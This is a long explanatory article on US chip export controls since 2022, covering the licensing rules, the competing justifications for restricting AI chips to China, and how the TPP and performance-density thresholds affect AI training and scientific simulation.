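# Chip export controls and scientific capability: whether restricting computing power can slow another country's research

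## What chip export controls are and what they are meant to affect

Chip export controls are laws that let a government decide who abroad may buy advanced processors and the machines that make them. The best-known are those of the United States, which in October 2022 restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). It has since extended the controls to more chips and more countries, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres in other countries. American officials justify the policy mainly on military grounds, but the controls also affect chemists, climate modellers and drug designers, who use the same chips.

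### AI chips and the two kinds of scientific computing

A laptop's ordinary processor works through long lists of varied instructions. It has between a few cores and a couple of hundred, and each core can do almost any task, such as comparing two values, jumping to another part of the program, or waiting for a keystroke. An AI chip is less versatile. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same simple calculation on different numbers at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first created to handle the 3D visuals of video games, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

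The design suits AI because training and using a model consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. An AI model is, in practice, a huge table of numbers called weights. To train it, a computer runs examples through the weights, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process. To use it, a computer runs a new input through the finished weights. Engineers split this work across many chips, linked by fast connections into a cluster. The amount of calculation available or used is called compute, and analysts count it in operations or in chips of a reference type, often the H100 made by the American company Nvidia.

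Scientists use compute in two ways that differ in how many digits the machine must keep. The first is simulation, in which the computer solves known equations of physics step by step. The main example in materials science is density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for calculating a material's properties from quantum mechanics. Simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits. Suppose two arrangements of the same atoms have energies of 1,234.5678 and 1,234.5671. The difference determines which arrangement is more stable, but a machine that keeps only three significant digits stores both as 1,230. Rounding errors also accumulate over millions of steps.

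AI training can use much less precise numbers, stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. If one weight is slightly off, the others compensate and the next update corrects some of the error. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process far more of them each second. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, about thirty times as many.

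A laboratory that only runs simulations can do a lot on a supercomputer with ordinary processors. It needs AI chips much more if it also uses the results to train an AI model that can predict further results with less computing, as many groups now do. The American rules also affect simulation, because the 2022 controls covered supercomputers and the chips that go into them.

### Few makers, many sellers

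Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips that other firms can buy. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory mounted right beside the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of this memory.

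Controls on advanced chips are possible because a government has to persuade or compel only a handful of firms, all of them in the United States or in places that rely on it for their defence. Several of these firms could each stop production of the most advanced chips by refusing to supply what they make. Keeping steel from a rival, by comparison, would require watching hundreds of producers in dozens of countries.

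The United States can apply its export controls to foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an item made wholly outside the United States, with no American parts, still falls under American law if it is the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. The rule covers nearly every advanced chip because nearly all of them are designed with American software or made with American machines. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin circuit, and told exporters to presume that all foreign chipmaking machines contain one.

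The legal reach of American controls does not guarantee that other governments will cooperate. When the first controls came out, Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) described them as unilateral and said their long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan followed. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. Allied cooperation is still unsettled, and Congress is considering a bill, the Match Act, under which American officials would first negotiate with allies over tools and then impose controls on foreign firms directly.

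The supply chain is also no longer concentrated once chips leave the factory. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that his company sells chips to computer makers, who combine them with other firms' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. The Straits Times quotes him calling this chain "very complicated" and conceding that smugglers move computers containing Nvidia chips. There are many such middlemen and no single one matters much, so it makes sense that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also applied controls earlier in the chain, where there are few firms. Its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, set out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test finished chips.

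### How an export control works

An export control starts from a list of goods. The American list gives each type a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted place or customer must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial (it refuses unless there is a special reason to agree), or case-by-case review, which has no presumption either way.

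The policy for reviewing licence applications can matter as much as the list of controlled chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review for export to China, subject to security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The H200 is a powerful chip, though a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. It still needed a licence, but BIS had begun to grant them.

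Some controls depend on who the buyer is, and others on how the goods will be used. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive specified goods without a licence, and on 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for passing Nvidia chips to China. Since 2023 the chip rules have also depended on where the buyer is headquartered, so shipments to a Chinese company's Malaysian branch need a licence, just as shipments to its parent do. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the rules before November 2026 required licences for shipments to about 40 countries and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent were in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

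Rented computing power was harder to fit into this scheme, because a Chinese company that logs in to a data centre in Malaysia receives the results of calculations rather than a chip. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice by requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or the other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

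Enforcement depends heavily on sellers, who must identify their customers, keep records, and resolve any warning sign (a "red flag" in the rules) before they ship. Violations can bring prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists these penalties in connection with a May 2025 warning from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS told companies that merely using certain Ascend processors, designed by the Chinese company Huawei, risked breaking American law. For a firm that relies on American technology, losing export privileges may be worse than the fine.

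### The American rules since 2022

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says that people often compare these rules to the American tax code because they are complex and change often. The main events up to early December 2026 follow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, of goods for supercomputers and of tools for making advanced chips |
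| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to chips designed to fall just below them, to more countries, and to companies abroad with headquarters in China |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and puts 140 more names on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement with tiers of countries, for compliance from 15 May |
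| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, which in effect bans it |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | The government reverses itself on the H20 and agrees to license sales in return for a share of the revenue |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China |
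| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders clear three more chip bills for the annual defence act; none is law yet |

The policy has tightened at some times and loosened at others. According to Reuters, the eighteen months between the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement allowed data-centre capacity to spread in countries such as Singapore, where operators could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

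The bills now before Congress would reduce the administration's discretion. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the ban in the revised bill as permanent. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism that tracks the location or inventory of exported chips, and the Match Act covers tools. The defence act has passed every year for half a century, so the bills have a good chance of passing.

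### From a rule to a change in power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance as targets of the controls, but not civil science. For the controls to affect research in general, and national power through research, several things must happen in sequence. A rule must keep chips out of a country, its organisations must then have less compute, their research must slow, and the country must end up weaker relative to its rival than it would have been. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold.

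To work, export controls must first keep chips out, which requires a government that refuses licences, sellers that comply, and inspectors who catch those that don't. All three have been in doubt. Licensing records released in November 2026 revealed that nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips had been approved for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Lau and colleagues add that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, so a count of approvals would overstate what China received. Looking only at the official rules would also miss the smuggling. The US Justice Department has charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with routing $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026). The same article cites public records showing that Chinese universities and research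 institutes acquired restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, as recently as November. Those purchases matter more here than the larger criminal cases because the buyers were researchers, though they don't show how many chips the controls kept out.

For the controls to slow research, fewer chip imports must also mean less computing power. This fails if an organisation can instead use Chinese chips, chips it bought before the rules took effect, or rented machines abroad. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Customs records of chips entering China would not have included them. Experts cited by The Straits Times say that Chinese chips use more power, cost more and give slower results than Nvidia's. Using Chinese chips would therefore reduce the shortfall in computing power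 without removing it.

Whether less compute slows research depends on how much of the research is computing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country's laboratories would have bought 100 units of compute, a rule blocks 80 of them, and domestic, rented and smuggled chips replace 40 of those. The laboratories have 60 units left. A project that used to take ten months, with three spent on computation and seven on bench work, now needs five months of computation. It takes twelve months in total, a fifth longer than before, although the rule blocked four-fifths of the chips. If the project had been entirely computation, as training an AI model nearly is, it would have taken almost seventeen months. This calculation assumes that researchers don't change how they work, but they would look for methods that need less computation. It also assumes that the project needs the kind of chip that is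 missing, which may not be true of 64-bit simulation.

The last step, from slower research to a change in power, is the hardest to observe. The research must bear on something over which states compete, the delay must last long enough to matter, and the country imposing the controls must lose less than its rival. One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out to BIS that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires a yearly report to Congress on how the controls affect the "scientific and technological leadership of the United States". Lost sales could weaken that leadership, since chip companies fund research from revenue, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Controls can also benefit a government more directly, even if they don't slow research, when it offers to relax a rule and the other side values the chips enough to give it something it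 wants in return.

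## The reasons given for restricting chips

The reasons given for the chip controls have changed along with the rules. Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, the White House spoke broadly of keeping a technological lead, but the Biden administration justified the rule itself by what China's armed forces might do with the chips. For its last major chip rule, in January 2025, the administration pointed to the danger of powerful AI in anyone's hands. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that controls would let American developers slow down without China overtaking them. Some officials, and the chip company Nvidia, believe that the United States gains more by selling. These differences matter for science because only some of the reasons would justify keeping chips from a Chinese materials laboratory.

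### Keeping chips from China's armed forces

Proponents of the military argument say China's armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced chips to design better weapons and fight more effectively. They argue that the United States can slow this by withholding chips that few others can make, and that it should do so as long as it limits the damage to its own industry.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restates the agency's 2022 conclusions. BIS expected foreign military and intelligence services to use AI for faster and more accurate decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also expected them to use AI to track citizens without regard for human rights. A related concern was the use of supercomputers to simulate weapons, which reduces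 the need for physical tests. In its 2023 rule, BIS added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction.

Critics reply that most weapons use older chips. A missile's guidance computer has to be rugged and reliable, and its processor may be many years old. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He meant this as proof that controls hurt, but it also suggests that an army can keep fighting with chips that no rule on AI processors would cover.

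This objection does not refute BIS's argument, because the argument concerns the computers that engineers use to design weapons and officers use to plan battles. Advanced chips do help with that work, though how much is less clear. The United States and the Soviet Union designed their Cold War warheads on machines slower than a modern phone, so a shortage of AI chips would not stop a state from designing nuclear weapons. The case is stronger for newer uses such as electronic warfare and automated planning, but there BIS predicted how armed forces would use the chips and did not measure how much worse they would do without them.

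Someone who accepts the military danger can still object that the controls harm civilian science. They restrict buyers mainly by country and headquarters. The same chip can simulate a shock wave in a warhead or in a turbine blade, so a rule meant to stop a weapons institute also stops engineers who design turbines. If most of a country's scientific computing is civilian, most of the research the rule obstructs is unrelated to its purpose.

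When commenters complained that the 2022 rule was too broad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible, and it narrowed some of the technical definitions. The narrower definitions help a company whose ordinary electronics fell under the rule by accident, but not a laboratory that wants the chips BIS means to control. A better reply is that a seller can't see what a cluster computes after delivery, and a military institute can order through a university, so an exemption for civilian research would be open to anyone who could pass as a civilian researcher.

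BIS exempts some civilian uses that are easy to recognise. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. An inspector could probably tell a recommender system from a weapons programme, but it would be much harder to tell a civilian physics simulation from a military one.

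### Keeping as large a lead as possible

In the same speech, Sullivan rejected what he called a "sliding scale". Under that policy, the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, so it could let older chips go to China as better ones came out. He said the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so much else depends on them. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan argued that Washington had been wrong to treat China as a copycat that would always need Western technology and to assume that the American lead would last.

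His argument is broader than the military one. He argued that a few technologies will largely determine national power, that computing contributes to all of them, and that China is determined to overtake the United States. Because a fixed gap of two generations might close, he thought the United States should widen it as far as it can. After the Biden administration ended, Chhabra (2025), a former National Security Council official who now works for Anthropic, made a similar argument at a Senate hearing, saying that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI.

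China's commerce ministry takes roughly the view that the controls target scientific capability in general. It described an American proposal for tighter controls as further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Sullivan's speech gives the charge some support. He said that advances in computing were "leading to new discoveries in virtually every scientific field", and that the United States should keep the largest possible lead because chips are foundational. If chips are worth withholding partly because science depends on them, slower Chinese science is part of the benefit. Under American export-control law, national security also requires leadership in science, as BIS noted in its 2023 rule.

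American officials deny that they want to hold China back in general. In a speech at the Brookings Institution, Sullivan (2023) described the controls as tailored measures on a narrow slice of technology and rejected Beijing's term for them, a "technology blockade". BIS has also called its approach calibrated. The list of controlled goods is short, but Beijing's complaint is about what people do with those goods. Even a short list can affect a great deal of activity when the goods on it are general-purpose computers.

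Sullivan's 2022 speech, like the rules, doesn't list slowing Chinese civilian science as a goal. Among the ways to keep the lead, he put investment at home ahead of export controls, and his examples included $52 billion for American chipmaking and a proposed computing resource for any researcher in the United States. But the argument for the largest possible lead could justify restricting chips even after they no longer helped to build weapons, because any computing power China gains would reduce the lead, even if the buyer is a cancer institute. Harm to civilian science, which is a side effect under the military argument, may therefore count as a small success under this one.

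### Misuse and theft

BIS justified the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 differently, arguing that advanced AI was itself dangerous, whoever held it. American intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security had concluded that AI could make it easier for people without expert training to develop chemical or biological weapons. A model could, for example, supply laboratory instructions and help correct mistakes. BIS also cited cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

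Officials chose to control chips because training the most advanced models takes large clusters of them, and a government that decides where those clusters can be built has some influence over who can make such models. A thief who copies a finished model's weights gets the result of all that training. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that every export of chips or weights adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. It therefore required a licence for every destination and made approval depend on the location, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security.

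In the same rule, BIS argued that medicine, climate modelling and education would not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted foreign organisations could obtain large numbers of chips. This is the most explicit recognition of civilian science in the official reasons. BIS did not extend the argument to China, which it still treated as a country of concern.

The problem with this argument is that dangerous capabilities can spread without exports of American chips or weights. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. Someone who wants help with a weapon may therefore only have to wait. A defender of the rule could answer that chip controls lengthen the wait, which gives hospitals, governments and software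 companies more time to prepare. That is a reasonable defence of a delay, but the language of proliferation suggests that the controls would do more than delay the spread.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that worry about the misuse of AI in general had already turned into worry about China in particular by 2022. The Trump administration later abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and the idea that exports to close allies also need a licence, but it kept the concern about diversion. When it added licence requirements for five more countries in November 2026, it cited a higher-than-normal risk that chips would end up elsewhere.

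### Buying time before AI automates research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported chip controls well before 2026. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's models came close to American ones at lower cost in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls more important. His later essays connect the controls to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

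1. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
2. Developers should therefore slow down and use the time for safety research.
3. They can't accept a slowdown in which an authoritarian state overtakes them.
4. Computing power largely determines whether China could overtake them.
5. The United States should therefore keep chips from China while it slows its own companies.

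Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates the acceleration in AI to the summer of 2026 and thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls chips the most important ingredient in developing AI.

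A lead in chips would matter most just before AI takes over research, because the supply of researchers would then depend on chips. While people do the work, a country with fewer chips can partly compensate with talent, and China has plenty. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours. Once AI systems do the work, a company has as many researchers as its chips can run. If two countries had equally good scientists but one had ten times as many chips, they might progress at similar speeds with human researchers, but automation would give the country with more chips ten times the staff, which it could use to make the next generation of AI systems better still.

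Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be. Ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times the progress, because they also need chips for experiments and the easiest discoveries come first. Much of the evidence that the acceleration has begun comes from the companies that build the models.

The third and fourth points have drawn a more specific challenge. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and that it would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones. Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and hear about ideas through publications and gossip. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. The article concludes that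 the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China and still keep its lead, though limits on how companies develop AI would remove a good part of that lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also expects an American slowdown to slow China.

If that is right, the United States can slow down without first slowing China by other means. There is still a case for controls, because part of ChinaTalk's reasoning is that China is short of chips. With plentiful chips, Chinese companies could test more ideas themselves and rely less on copying. On this view, controls make an American slowdown safer but aren't a precondition for it. The blogger Zvi takes a similar position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports the three chip bills that Amodei endorses, but thinks the danger of losing to China is a weaker objection to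 slowing down than Amodei does.

Amodei wants China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips, its smuggling routes and its use of data centres abroad, which also creates a diplomatic problem. The Chinese policy commentator Xiang Ligang, whom Stan quotes, calls the proposal hostile for this reason. Amodei addressed a related question in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that fear of a race and support for export controls "aren't really opposed", because he worries about a race in which the two countries are equally matched. Supporters of the controls can accept that reasoning, but it gives the Chinese government little reason to agree to be the weaker party.

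Anthropic also has money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company leads the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and reportedly plans to tell investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that Anthropic competes with free Chinese models. It also needs enormous numbers of AI chips, so it could benefit as a customer if fewer went to China. But according to Chhabra, Anthropic refuses to sell access to its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, which presumably costs it revenue. Although a commercial interest doesn't make an argument false, it is a good reason to want outside evidence for the parts that depend on Anthropic's word, above all the claim about how fast AI is now improving itself.

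### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Supporters of selling chips to China agree that the two countries are rivals, but conclude that the United States should sell China chips good enough to keep it buying, while withholding the best ones. They argue that China will develop AI with or without American chips. If it uses American ones, Chinese programmers will write their software for American products, and American companies will earn revenue to pay for the next generation. Otherwise, in their view, Huawei will gain the customers, money and practical experience it needs to compete worldwide.

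Howard Lutnick, as commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. At about the same time, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, warned against handing Huawei the whole Chinese market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had called the controls a failure that May because they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia's interest is even clearer than Anthropic's, since it makes the chips and China was one of its largest markets.

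The dependence would come mostly from software. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools that works only with Nvidia's products, and scientific groups have spent years writing code with it. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that code, so a laboratory that can still buy Nvidia chips has little reason to switch.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not make this argument in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026. BIS cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and called the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", but did not explain how selling chips to China would serve that leadership. It attached licence conditions, partly to ensure that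 China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. That standard is much weaker than Sullivan's. A country with 90 per cent of American computing power would meet it, though the United States would be very far from having the largest possible lead.

Amodei rejects the dependence argument. According to Analytics India Magazine, he thinks spreading American products may make sense for network equipment, but that AI is too powerful to treat the same way. In January 2026 he called the H200 sales "crazy" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)). His objection is about timing, because if AI transforms research and war within a few years, China will benefit from the chips long before the United States benefits from China's dependence on them.

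China also might not become dependent on American chips. A buyer who expects to lose a supplier looks for another one, and the US government's reversal over the H20 in 2025 showed how quickly its rules can change. Chinese officials would be careless to rely on such a supplier, and they could buy American chips while still paying Huawei to improve its own. Huang and Sacks might answer that refusing to sell helps Huawei even more. Refusing probably does help Huawei's sales, but whether it helps Huawei's technology depends on manufacturing, where controls on chipmaking tools also hold the company back.

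In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a political scientist and former American ambassador to Russia, argues that China's dependence on the world economy gives its leaders more to lose by invading Taiwan. He wants trade to continue, with limits on technology that threatens American security. In his view, the dependence comes from trade as a whole, so it doesn't require selling China any particular AI chip.

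### Which reasons conflict

The aims of denying China computing power and keeping it dependent on American chips conflict when the government decides whether to allow a particular chip's sale. Nvidia can keep Chinese developers away from Huawei only by offering a chip better than Huawei's best, but denial requires the government to block any chip that would improve on what China already has.

Suppose that, on a made-up scale, Huawei's best chip rates 40, the chip Nvidia offers China rates 60, and Nvidia's best rates 100. Chinese buyers choose the Nvidia chip because it is 50% more powerful than Huawei's, and someone concerned about weapons would refuse the sale for the same reason. When Huawei reaches 60, Nvidia has to offer perhaps 80 to keep its customers. The limit then rises with Huawei's progress, and the United States is back to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. American companies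 still have the chip that rates 100, as supporters of sales can point out, but Chinese companies can link many weaker chips into one cluster, so the number sold matters as well as the quality.

Sacks's own description of the race with China makes the chip sales harder to defend. 80,000 Hours quotes him arguing against slowing down because the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". If every month counts, a sale that helps China catch up by even two months is a significant loss for the United States, unless it sets Huawei back by more.

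In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promises in a single sentence to promote American technology around the world and to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. These aims are compatible if the customers are in Brazil and the threat is in China, but they conflict when the customer is Chinese. The agency also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. It is unusual for a regulator to announce this about its own work, and WilmerHale reads it as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

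The table applies each reason, on its own, to three possible buyers.

| Reason | A large Chinese AI company | A Chinese materials laboratory that wants a few chips | A Brazilian data centre without Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military denial | Refuse, unless military use can be ruled out | Refuse, unless military use can be ruled out | Sell |
| Largest possible lead | Refuse | Refuse | Sell |
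| Misuse and theft | Refuse | Little reason to refuse | Sell, with security conditions |
| Time to slow down | Refuse | Little reason to refuse | Sell, if Chinese companies can't rent the chips later |
| Dependence | Sell, but not the best chips | Sell | Sell |

All the reasons given for restricting chips support limits on large AI companies, but only some support limits on laboratories. People concerned about misuse or self-improvement worry mostly about very large clusters, because a few chips can't train a leading model, though they can run a smaller one that somebody else has trained. A government with only those concerns could limit the total computing power each buyer controls and leave most laboratories alone. A government that wants to prevent military use, or to keep the largest possible lead, has reason to restrict individual chips as well.

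## How the rules measure and restrict computing power

BIS restricts chips by their specifications rather than by product name, because a manufacturer could evade a list of names by altering a chip slightly and renaming it. The choice of specifications matters to scientists because a chip that is very good at AI may be poor at simulation.

### Total processing performance and performance density

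The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so doubling the rate gives the operations per second that manufacturers usually advertise. The formula includes bit length because a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long does about the same amount of work.

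Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It can also do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives about the same TPP. When bit lengths give different values, the highest one counts. BIS ignores the faster rates that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

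In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that had both a high processing rate and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China. These chips kept the high processing rate but had slower connections. A year later BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion and introduced performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.

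A limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone would have encouraged manufacturers to divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit. Small chips made with advanced methods have a high performance density, so the second measure covers them. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out the thresholds. A chip that meets any one row of the table falls under the controls.

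| Group in the American list | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful data-centre chips | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, weaker chips that can still train large AI systems | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The upper limits are just below Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 with a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6. The density rules make it expensive to get close to the TPP limits. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 is exempt from licensing only if its density is below 1.6, which requires about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon. A lithography machine can print roughly 860 square millimetres in one exposure, so the chip would need four large pieces of silicon. It would have less than a third of the performance of an H100, which uses one piece.

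Nvidia designed the H20 around these numbers. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below 3.2. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" of chips that meet the letter of the rule but defeat its purpose, and says BIS wanted notice before companies exported them. In April 2025 the government went further and required a licence for the H20. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. The 2023 thresholds had included neither. Nvidia also said officials were worried that such chips could be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

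### Chips for AI and chips for simulation

Training an AI model consists mostly of low-precision arithmetic, so TPP is a fair measure of how useful a chip is for training. When running a finished model, a chip often spends more time waiting for weights to arrive from memory than calculating, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between chip and memory each second, matters more. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, which made it good for running models but mediocre for training them.

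Simulation depends on the 64-bit rate and, again, on memory bandwidth. Density functional theory (DFT) programs, for instance, multiply large matrices, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and compute Fourier transforms, during which those units often wait for data. TPP is a poor guide to either requirement. The table combines the manufacturers' specifications with TPP figures from National Law Review and a figure for the H20 calculated in the same way.

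| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Peak 64-bit operations (trillions a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 67 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 67 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | 163 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | 37 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | about 8,000 | about 1 |

The B300 has the highest TPP in the table but is nearly useless for conventional 64-bit simulation. Nvidia cut back the chip's 64-bit circuits, which few AI companies use, to make room for the 4-bit arithmetic they want. AMD's MI325X has less than half the B300's TPP but does more than a hundred times as many 64-bit operations per second. Software can combine many lower-precision operations to reach 64-bit precision, which narrows the gap for some matrix calculations, but a laboratory that simulates crystals would still have good reason to choose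 the MI325X.

A chip built only for simulation would still be controlled. If an engineer removed everything from an H100 except its 64-bit arithmetic, the chip would have a TPP of 67 times 64, or 4,288. At the same size, its density would be 5.3, which puts it in the lower controlled group. The MI325X's 64-bit arithmetic alone gives a TPP above 10,000. So the 2023 thresholds restrict powerful accelerators for either kind of science, even though they don't rank simulation chips sensibly.

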